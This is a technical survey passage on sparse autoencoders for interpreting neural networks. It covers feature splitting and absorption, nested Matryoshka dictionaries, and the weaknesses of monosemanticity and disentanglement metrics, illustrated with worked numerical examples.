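Bricken and colleagues called it feature splitting when a larger dictionary divides a concept among several features. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

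Two of the three features were easy to tell apart because one activated mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. No one had been looking for a feature that separates encoded text from other encoded data.

The split between letters and digits also affects the model's predictions. If a token in a base64 string is a digit, the next token can't be another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. The feature for digits therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token. The finer features pick up a real distinction, but the coarser feature was also correct.

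In one of the larger dictionaries, splitting produced over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator", while a narrower one for machine-learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The features didn't form a neat tree, since those in a dictionary of one size could both split and merge to give those in the next.

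Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary returns coarser versions that cover roughly the same content. If they are right, dictionary size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one. A completeness score would penalize splitting, but a reader who finds both halves of a split feature can add them together.

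### General features with holes in them

Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines features that form a hierarchy, where the specific one never occurs without the general one. For instance, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. The paper describes a feature in one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

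The model still had the information about the first letter, since a linear probe found it in the activations and the model could spell the word. To locate it, Chanin and colleagues compared the direction of the "short" feature with the probe's direction for S. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this word as the S feature typically was on its own, so it contributed a similar amount to the S feature along the S direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Doing so had no significant effect when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe's.

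The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let g and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". Suppose that 20 per cent of inputs contain only g and 5 per cent contain g + s, the frequencies in a toy data set that Chanin and colleagues used. A faithful dictionary has the entries g and s, while an absorbing one has g and (g + s)/√2 and switches the first entry off whenever the second is on.

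| Input | Frequency | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word starting with S | 75% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Another word starting with S | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Average sum of strengths | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbing code has a lower L1 penalty and fewer active features. A simple encoder can produce it by computing the first entry as the dot product of the input with g − s, which is 1 for g and 0 for g + s. Chanin and colleagues prove that within a family of codes between these two, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided the specific feature sometimes occurs. Their proof allows the second direction to be longer than 1, which makes the reduction larger, but the penalty also falls if that direction's length is fixed.

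Trained autoencoders behaved as the calculation predicts. When the toy data set's four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, it learned the absorbing code. If the general feature also varied in strength, absorption was partial, and a typical code for the two together was (0.22, 1.27) in the order of the table. Replacing the L1 penalty with a version of TopK didn't help, because TopK limits the number of active features and absorption frees one of them for something else.

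Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by looking for tokens whose first letter the probe identified but for which no SAE feature for that letter activated. They counted a case only if a single other feature pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

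In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on dictionaries of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features differ between tokens. With an average of 40 features active per token, it had an absorption rate of 0.49, so a user who relied on its first-letter features would miss about half of the words they appear to cover. First letters are a convenient test because the right answers are known, but the rate for other concepts could be quite different.

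Absorption is a particular problem for anyone using a feature as a detector. The S feature activates only on words starting with S, so it passes a test of specificity. People can find the S words it misses only if they already have a list of words that should activate it.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues proposed keeping general and specific features in the same dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and reconstructs each activation several times, using only the first m features, with a larger m each time. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, m was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of the five reconstructions.

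The example with "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose g belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature comes later. If g is active on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only s, which gives a squared error of 1 on 5 per cent of inputs, or 0.05 on average. If g is inactive on "short", the dictionary misses both directions and the average error doubles to 0.10. With an L1 coefficient of 0.2, absorption would reduce the penalty by less than 0.02, so it would now raise the total loss. But this works only if the two features enter at different dictionary sizes. If both belong to the smallest dictionary, absorption reduces the penalty by as much as before.

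On a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature and the general one no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general one without the hole. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token, point the same way:

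| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionaries took about 50 per cent longer to train, but they were also better at isolating concepts. Removing a concept's features impaired a classifier for that concept and had little effect on classifiers for others. Most measures held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, whereas those of other designs often got worse. A language model rated the features about as easy to interpret as those of BatchTopK. There was no comparable study with human readers.

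This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, and it suggests that much absorption comes from the training objective rather than from the model under study. Researchers still have to choose the five sizes, and different sizes could put the boundary between general and specific features elsewhere. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same features in another run. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also aims at hierarchical features, using an encoder based on matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time instead of computing all their strengths at once.

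### Is there a right list of features?

The conjecture about "true features" implies that researchers could eventually stop choosing how fine a feature should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a list of true features would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its features divides into smaller ones. They call units with all these properties canonical, and argue that SAEs don't find them.

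They tested completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. For GPT-2, they used eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding a feature tended to reduce the squared error if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7, because it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a feature above that threshold tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Such features could still replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found that when a dictionary was doubled in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented something new, while the rest represented concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, but more sparsely.

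To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It broke down an "Einstein" feature into a combination of parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Chanin and colleagues mention another part, "starts with E", which looks like a general spelling feature that the Einstein feature had absorbed. The parts often resembled features from smaller dictionaries. Some large-dictionary features were also close to several small-dictionary features, just as a feature for blue squares would be close to both a feature for blue and a feature for squares.

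Bricken and colleagues would expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, since they thought that only an unlimited dictionary would contain the full list. The combined features are more damaging to the conjecture, because if larger dictionaries increasingly store combinations such as blue squares, making them even larger won't produce a list of basic parts.

But the Einstein example doesn't prove that the model represents Einstein by combining nationality and profession. Bricken and colleagues point out that two features may have similar directions because they have similar effects on later layers. A direction for Einstein could therefore overlap with one for scientists even if the model retrieves facts about Einstein as an individual. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, and there is no reason to think that the parts it finds are final.

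Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. For now, they recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This advice is sensible when the purpose is practical and the result can be measured. For example, the single coarse feature would be enough to flag any base64 string in a document, while someone studying how a model handles encoded text would need the finer ones. The advice is less helpful to a researcher who wants to find out which concepts the model uses.

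### The network that draws giraffes

An SAE's features may differ from the network's own in kind as well as in granularity. In one thought experiment, a network draws any animal someone asks for. Its early layers turn the request into about fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw an animal with those properties. Nothing in the later layers represents a giraffe as such. Yet an SAE fitted to the fifty numbers might well learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because activating one animal feature is sparser than activating fifty property features.

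For example, suppose a layer has three dimensions, one each for furriness, size and neck length, and the data contain four animals. One possible dictionary has an entry for each property, and another has an entry of length 1 for each animal.

| Animal | Furriness, size, neck length | Sum of strengths, property entries | Strength of the animal's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.10 | 1.36 |
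| Elephant | 0.1, 1.0, 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Sheep | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| Mouse | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four animals exactly. The property dictionary always has three active features and the animal dictionary has one. If the animals are equally common, the average L1 penalty is 1.43λ for properties and 1.04λ for animals, so training favours the animal dictionary. A researcher would then have four clearly interpretable features in three dimensions and might take this for superposition, although the network uses three perpendicular variables. The division into four animals comes from the data, so an SAE can find features for them even in a network that merely preserves the differences between them.

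Researchers can test which description the network uses by trying a combination that never occurred in the data, such as a small, furry animal with a very long neck, (0.9, 0.1, 1.0). The animal dictionary can't represent this animal, because neck length is at most 1.11 times size in all four animal entries, and no sum of them with positive strengths can exceed that ratio. If a researcher writes the new animal's numbers into the layer and the network draws it correctly, the later layers must be using the properties.

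Another test is to start from the elephant and raise the value for neck length in small steps. If the later layers compute with properties, the neck in the drawing should lengthen steadily. If they respond to whole animals, the drawing should stay an elephant for a while and then change abruptly. A third test is to fit an SAE to the same network with random weights. Features that look equally good there can't be evidence of what the network learned.

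The case for the sparse description is stronger for a language model, which does many different things. The properties of animals, for example, are irrelevant to most text. Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks with fifty dense variables each, and any one input involves a single task. Each of the 50,000 variables is then active on about one input in a thousand. Although dense within their task, the variables are sparse over the whole dataset, so an SAE could find them. A dictionary of 50,000 entries has room for them all. If each task also involves 1,000 objects, a dictionary would need a million entries to have one for every object, and only at that size could the objects completely replace the properties. A very large dictionary may therefore be a worse guide to the model's own variables than a moderately sized one.

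Representing "giraffe" itself is also useful in a language model. The fact that giraffes live in Africa doesn't follow from their size or neck length, so recalling such facts requires some way to distinguish giraffes from everything else. The thought experiment is most convincing for a network, or part of one, that does a single job with the same variables every time. Searching for a few dense factors seems the better starting point in that case.

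### Angles, circles and rows of detectors

The two traditions disagree most plainly about what one feature is when the quantity is continuous. Disentanglement researchers count an angle as one factor, even though the β-VAE used two units to represent it. Geometrically, the angle's values form a circle in a plane, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE can describe the same circle with a set of detectors, each active over a small range of angles.

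If the detectors are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, an angle that lies φ away from its detector leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaged over the whole circle, this gives:

| Detectors | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of detectors reduces the error to roughly a quarter, and no number stands out as the right one. A dictionary with no size limit would keep splitting the circle, so a truly continuous feature has no finite list of "true features" to converge on. The circle can instead be represented by four entries, one for each positive and negative direction of the two axes. These reconstruct every angle exactly, but two usually have to be active at once, and their strengths add up to 1.27 on average, compared with slightly less than 1 for a single detector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*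 (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes SAEs in general as approximating curved surfaces, or manifolds, with flat patches.

Language models arrange some concepts in circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon. In GPT-2, a cluster of SAE features was needed to reproduce the circle of weekdays, so examining any one of them alone would not reveal the circle. The researchers at first saw nothing between neighbouring days. But when they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday", the activations moved slightly towards Sunday, and with phrases such as "very late on Monday" they moved slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

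Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation along it in equal steps. In an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. In a late layer the change was smoother, which agrees with earlier work by Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). But an activation so close to the output translates fairly directly into word probabilities, so smooth behaviour there is little evidence of how the model represents the days.

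They also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Clock times shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Remarks about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally strong push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

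As a sentence became less definite about which of two days it meant, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, staying in line with one of the two days rather than filling the gap between them. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues removed this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

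Seven narrow detectors seem to describe weekdays better than one continuous angle does. The sensitivity measurements alone would be weaker evidence, because low sensitivity may not mark the states a model really uses, and the scores for the weekday words account for part of the pattern. The tests with clock times and ordinary text don't assume that low sensitivity marks those states. A list of seven features still omits the order of the days, such as Monday being next to Tuesday, which shows only in the angles between the features' directions. The model may not need this order. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), in which a model represented cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for its calculation, and by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who showed that correlations in the training data can produce such arrangements.

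Weekdays may also suit separate detectors unusually well, since there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues did not test colour, which varies continuously and has far more shades than names.

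## Judging a feature when no concepts have been listed

Whatever the dictionary's size, researchers have no list of concepts to check its features against. To judge whether a feature is monosemantic, they can only look at the inputs that activate it and ask what those inputs have in common. A person or a language model can decide this, or a formula can measure how similar the inputs are. These methods work fairly well for a single feature, but they give much weaker evidence about a whole dictionary, and even dictionaries of random directions can get good scores.

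### Reading what activates a feature

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at the tokens that activated each one and the next tokens it made more likely, then wrote an interpretation. He scored each interpretation out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the predicted tokens fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature or neuron quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

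Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their strongest activations. Jermyn therefore divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and rated examples from each interval separately. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis for a typical neuron. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the only rater worked on the project. The sample also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were inactive or extremely rare.

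To test more features, Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude write a description of each one and then use only that description to predict the feature's activations on new text. They scored each description by the rank correlation between 540 predicted and actual activations. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. In a second test, Claude used the description to predict which tokens the feature makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The second test provides independent evidence because the autoencoder's training does not use a feature's effect on the output.

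Later work often uses a simpler score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model describes a feature and then predicts which of M new passages will activate it. The score is

(number of correct predictions) / M

The result depends heavily on which passages the test includes. If a feature is active in 1 per cent of passages and the test draws passages at random, a judge who always answers "inactive" scores 99 per cent. If the test adds only the passages with the strongest activations, the judge has to distinguish strong activations from none but never sees weak ones.

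A rating also depends on what the rater knows. A rater who didn't decode the strings would have marked the base64 feature for encoded text as uninterpretable. For some data, a language model may not be a suitable judge. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies features that respond to satellite pixels, and points out that a language model can read the text that activates a feature, but the meaning of a pixel has to come from maps of what is on the ground.

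### How alike are the activating images?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the description with a measure of similarity. Their MonoSemanticity score uses a separate image model to turn every image into a vector, called its embedding. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The score also rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With aₙ as the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

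MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums cover all pairs of different images. A pair counts fully if both images activate the unit as strongly as possible, and not at all if either has an activation of zero. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights, but Benson and colleagues follow the released code, which uses the weighted mean above.

Suppose we have four pictures, two of cats and two of cars. The two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two car pictures, and a cat picture and a car picture have a similarity of 0.1.

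| Unit | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Weighted mean | Divided by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| A cat and a car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Cats strongly, a car weakly | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

For the last unit, the pair of cats has a weight of 1, and each cat paired with the first car has a weight of 0.1. The weighted mean is therefore (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.01)/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.68. Dividing by the number of pairs, six, instead of the total weight would rank this unit above the one that responds only to cats, simply because it is more active.

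Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with DINOv2 as the separate image model. For the last layer and a Matryoshka autoencoder, the results were:

| Units | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE with as many features as neurons | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| SAE with 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| SAE with 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 |

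Even without extra features, about 90 per cent of the SAE's units scored higher than the original neurons. The best score is a poor summary of a dictionary because it keeps rising as the dictionary grows, while the average falls. It can also come from a unit that is active on only two images. That unit's score is the similarity of the single pair, so two near-duplicates give a score close to 1. Benson and colleagues leave out features active on fewer than 20 samples.

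To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was only 56 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but at least 93 per cent when they differed by more than 0.5. The score is therefore suitable for finding large differences between units, but not for ranking units with similar scores. Because people saw only the strongest activations, the study can't show whether the score is sensible for weak ones.

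### Dense units and the choice of embedding

The original neurons all scored almost the same, 0.0135 with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, more likely because they are dense than because they are all equally unclear. Suppose a unit's values follow a bell curve and range from four standard deviations below the mean to four above it. After rescaling, a typical image has an activation of 0.5, and a pair of typical images has a weight of 0.25. Two images at three standard deviations above the mean have a weight of 0.77, only about three times as much. Since there are far more typical images, the score is close to the average similarity of all pairs, whatever the most strongly activating images have in common.

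Benson and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite data. The average similarity of their images was 0.262. The original dimensions scored 0.265 on average, and the components from PCA and independent component analysis, two older methods that produce dense units, both scored 0.262.

A unit that tracked brightness or orientation perfectly would probably score just as low, because it is informative on every image and the images it responds to differ in everything else. The MonoSemanticity score is therefore not a fair way to compare a disentangled code with a sparse dictionary. It also exaggerates how much clearer SAE features are than neurons, since part of the difference in scores comes from sparsity alone.

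The separate image model determines the average similarity, and with it the lowest score a researcher should expect. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller version of CLIP, the original neurons' average rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and that of the SAE with 4 times as many features rose from 0.23 to 0.62, though the units themselves were unchanged. Most of the difference disappears if we divide the SAE's gain over the neurons by the largest gain possible, given a maximum score of 1. The result is 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. Scores from the two image models also agreed with people about equally often, so the choice of model affects the level of the scores more than their usefulness for comparing units.

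Comparisons between papers are still risky. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures similarity with the same model whose embeddings the autoencoder decomposes. This makes the test less independent, because a feature is a direction in that embedding space and inputs far along it tend to be similar there. The paper also measures whether the inputs that activate a feature mostly belong to one class, which requires labels.

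### Overlap between sets of active units

According to Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, there is no consensus on how to define or measure the monosemanticity of SAE units. They object that the existing measures depend on labels or on an outside embedding. Their Tversky score, named after a psychologist's theory of similarity, needs neither. It counts a unit as active on an input if its activation is above its mean on the training data, and describes each input by the set of its active units. For two inputs with the sets A and B, the similarity is

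|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of units active on both inputs, |A \ B| the number active only on the first and |B \ A| the number active only on the second. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the similarity is the number of units active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of inputs that activate it.

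Suppose a unit for wings is active on three pictures, two of birds and one of an aeroplane. The first bird picture activates the units for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and the second activates the units for wings, beak, feathers and branch. The two pictures share three of five units, so their similarity is 0.60. The aeroplane picture activates the units for wings, metal, runway and sky. Its similarity is 2/6 = 0.33 to the first bird picture and 1/7 = 0.14 to the second. The score for the wings unit is the average of these three similarities, 0.36. The beak unit is active only on the two bird pictures, so its score is 0.60.

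Filus and Pokuciński compared the two scores on 54 autoencoders, 18 for each of three models. They used each model's own embedding for the MonoSemanticity score and computed the rank correlation between the scores across units.

| Model | Average similarity of its image embeddings | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.93, above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
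| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.90 |

They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its embeddings, which all point in similar directions and so inflate the MonoSemanticity score. This explains why CLIP always scored highest on it, while the three models' Tversky scores were closer together. But the correlations also depend on the number of active units. With the same CLIP embeddings and a similar type of autoencoder, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.35 with about 10 active units per image and between 0.87 and 0.90 with about 64.

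One reason may be that the minimum Tversky score depends on the number of active units per input. Two inputs that activate the same unit share at least that unit. If each has 10 active units and they share only that one, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active units it is 1/127, or 0.008. These minimums are not negligible, since the average score in one of the DINOv3 autoencoders was only 0.084. If each input activates only one unit, every unit scores 1, even one that responds to both cats and cars. Filus and Pokuciński recognise that such patterns of joint activity can make the score misleading, and suggest also checking how much the embeddings vary among the inputs that activate a unit.

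In some cases the Tversky score does seem to be the better guide. For DINOv3, one unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05 on the Tversky measure. It scored about 0.3 on the MonoSemanticity measure, slightly above a unit that responded to islands and musical instruments. Filus and Pokuciński also removed the features most important for recognising a class of objects and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. If an autoencoder has clear features, removing a few should reduce accuracy more. Neither score was consistently better at predicting this drop. With four features removed, the correlation between average score and the drop in accuracy for CLIP was 0.86 with the Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score. For BLIP2 the MonoSemanticity score had the higher correlation, at 0.75 compared with 0.62, and for DINOv3 the two were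 nearly equal.

Broad concepts also get lower values on both scores. A unit for red may have one clear meaning, but it responds to apples, cars and dresses, which look different and activate different units. Splitting it into units for red apples, red cars and red dresses would raise the scores without making the meaning any clearer. Pach and colleagues' results on species photographs fit this. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with five levels, the average MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 at the first and broadest level to 0.24 at the last. Selecting a dictionary by its average score may therefore favour narrower features even when they are no clearer than broad ones.

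### Random dictionaries with good scores

Random directions should score poorly if these scores measure what an autoencoder has learned. Benson and colleagues trained autoencoders whose feature directions stayed at random values, so that only the encoder could learn. On one set of satellite embeddings, the random dictionary averaged a MonoSemanticity score of 0.437. Fully trained dictionaries scored between 0.463 and 0.472, and a unit equally active everywhere would score 0.262. The random dictionary therefore achieved 83 to 87 per cent of the trained dictionaries' improvement over such a unit. On a second set, the figure was about 65 per cent. But the trained dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings far better, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained on the first set.

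Language models give similar results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values got automated interpretability scores close to those of fully trained ones. With a random encoder, about 30 per cent of the features still scored above 0.7. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model itself and found that features from random and trained models could have similar scores.

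Bricken and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar control. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and fitted a dictionary to the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file", and they couldn't make much sense of the others. The two findings are compatible. A single-token feature is so easy to describe and predict that it can get a perfect score on an automated test, though a person may notice that it reflects the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Benson and colleagues recommend reporting the MonoSemanticity score alongside those of a uniformly active unit and a random dictionary, to show how much the training added.

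### A perfect score for a scattered concept

A dictionary can also do well on all these tests and still be hard to use. For example, a set of pictures might each show one of 1,000 equally common animals. The similarity between two pictures is 1 if they show the same animal and 0 otherwise. The dictionary has ten features for each animal. Each picture of a parrot activates exactly one of the ten parrot features, chosen at random, with strength 1.

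Every feature has a MonoSemanticity score of 1, because all the pictures that activate it show the same animal. Its Tversky score is also 1, because any two of those pictures activate the same units. A rater would describe each of the ten features as "parrots" and would usually predict its activations without error. The description is wrong only for parrots that activate one of the other nine features, and a random sample of 50 pictures that don't activate the feature has only about a 4 per cent chance of containing such a parrot. But anyone who used a single feature to find parrots would miss 90 per cent of them.

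Pach and colleagues checked for duplicates by comparing the 16 images that most activated each unit. Of about 75 million pairs, only 20 shared more than half of their combined images. This is good evidence against features that respond to the same images, but the ten parrot features would pass the check because they share no images. Real dictionaries can scatter concepts in similar ways through splitting and absorption.

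Feature scores also don't reveal missing concepts. If we delete all ten parrot features, the remaining 9,990 still have perfect scores, so the dictionary's average is still perfect. If some features were unclear, deleting them would raise the average. A researcher can notice the gap only by checking the reconstruction error, which doesn't identify the missing concept, or by starting from a list of concepts that should be there.

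Weak activations are a problem even within a single feature. Suppose a feature activates with strength 1 on images of parrots and with strength 0.05 on an equal number of images of unrelated things. Pairs of parrot images then have 91 per cent of the total weight, so the MonoSemanticity score is still about 0.91. The Tversky score ignores activations below its threshold and treats all those above it alike, so it doesn't compare weak activations with strong ones either.

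The effect is large in practice. Of all the tokens that activated the Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity*, 81 per cent were in Arabic script. The share was 98 per cent when the feature was strongly active, but only 25 per cent when it was barely active. Even 25 per cent is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the data, so a weak activation carries some information, although the label "Arabic script" is usually wrong for it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such features may point slightly away from the correct directions. They could detect the problem because they examined the whole range of activations and because a computer can easily recognise Arabic characters. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such simple check.

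## Testing features against known concepts

With a list of concepts, a researcher can look for problems that scores for single features miss, such as a concept spread over many features or absent from the dictionary. Researchers usually label a set of inputs with the concepts and compare the labels with the features' activations. Disentanglement researchers already had metrics for this, and others have begun to apply them to sparse autoencoders. But a high score doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will change only its own concept.

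### Correlation, modularity and completeness

The simplest of these metrics is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each factor, it finds the unit whose activation correlates most strongly with the factor's value, and then averages these correlations:

MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(cᵢ, zⱼ)|

Here K is the number of factors, cᵢ is the activation of unit i and zⱼ is the value of factor j. The score is 1 if every factor has a unit that follows it exactly, apart from scale. In some versions, each unit can be matched with only one factor.

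The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, give more detail. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and the first of these is the property called modularity here. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. A researcher trains a probe to predict each factor from all the units, and reads off the importance Rᵢⱼ of unit i for factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1. For modularity, each unit's importances are divided by their total, so that they also add up to 1:

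Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the unit's importance is spread over the factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's total importance, so units that the probe doesn't use have no effect.

Completeness applies the same idea to each factor. With L units,

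Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Completeness is 1 for a factor if a single unit predicts the factor and 0 if all units contribute equally to the prediction. The overall score, C, is the average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's average error in predicting the factors. Eastwood and colleagues added explicitness, which is high if a simple probe predicts the factors as well as a powerful one.

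### Scores for the coloured shapes

We can score the codes for the sixteen coloured shapes by hand if we assume that units with symmetrical roles are equally important. Each entry below gives modularity, then completeness.

| Code | List: colour, shape | List: eight words, "red" to "star" | List: sixteen coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dense units | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| The same two units, rotated by 45° | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
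| Eight units | 1 and 1/3 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Sixteen units | 0 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

In the eight-unit code, for example, four units share the importance for colour equally, so completeness for colour is 1 − log₈4, or 1/3. Each of those units matters only for colour, so its modularity is 1. In the sixteen-unit code, the unit for red triangles matters as much for colour as for shape, so its modularity is 0 when measured against those two concepts, but 1 when measured against the list of sixteen coloured shapes.

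All four codes contain the same information, so a sufficiently powerful probe would give each an informativeness of 1. A linear probe can recover colour and shape exactly from the rotated code. That code's modularity and completeness are both 0, but its MCC is 0.71 because each unit has that correlation with each factor.

In these terms, strict disentanglement requires both modularity and completeness, while monosemanticity requires only modularity, relative to a list of concepts. The eight-unit code therefore fails the strict test for colour and shape but would satisfy a researcher looking for monosemantic units. Low completeness matters to that researcher only if it makes a concept hard to find or control.

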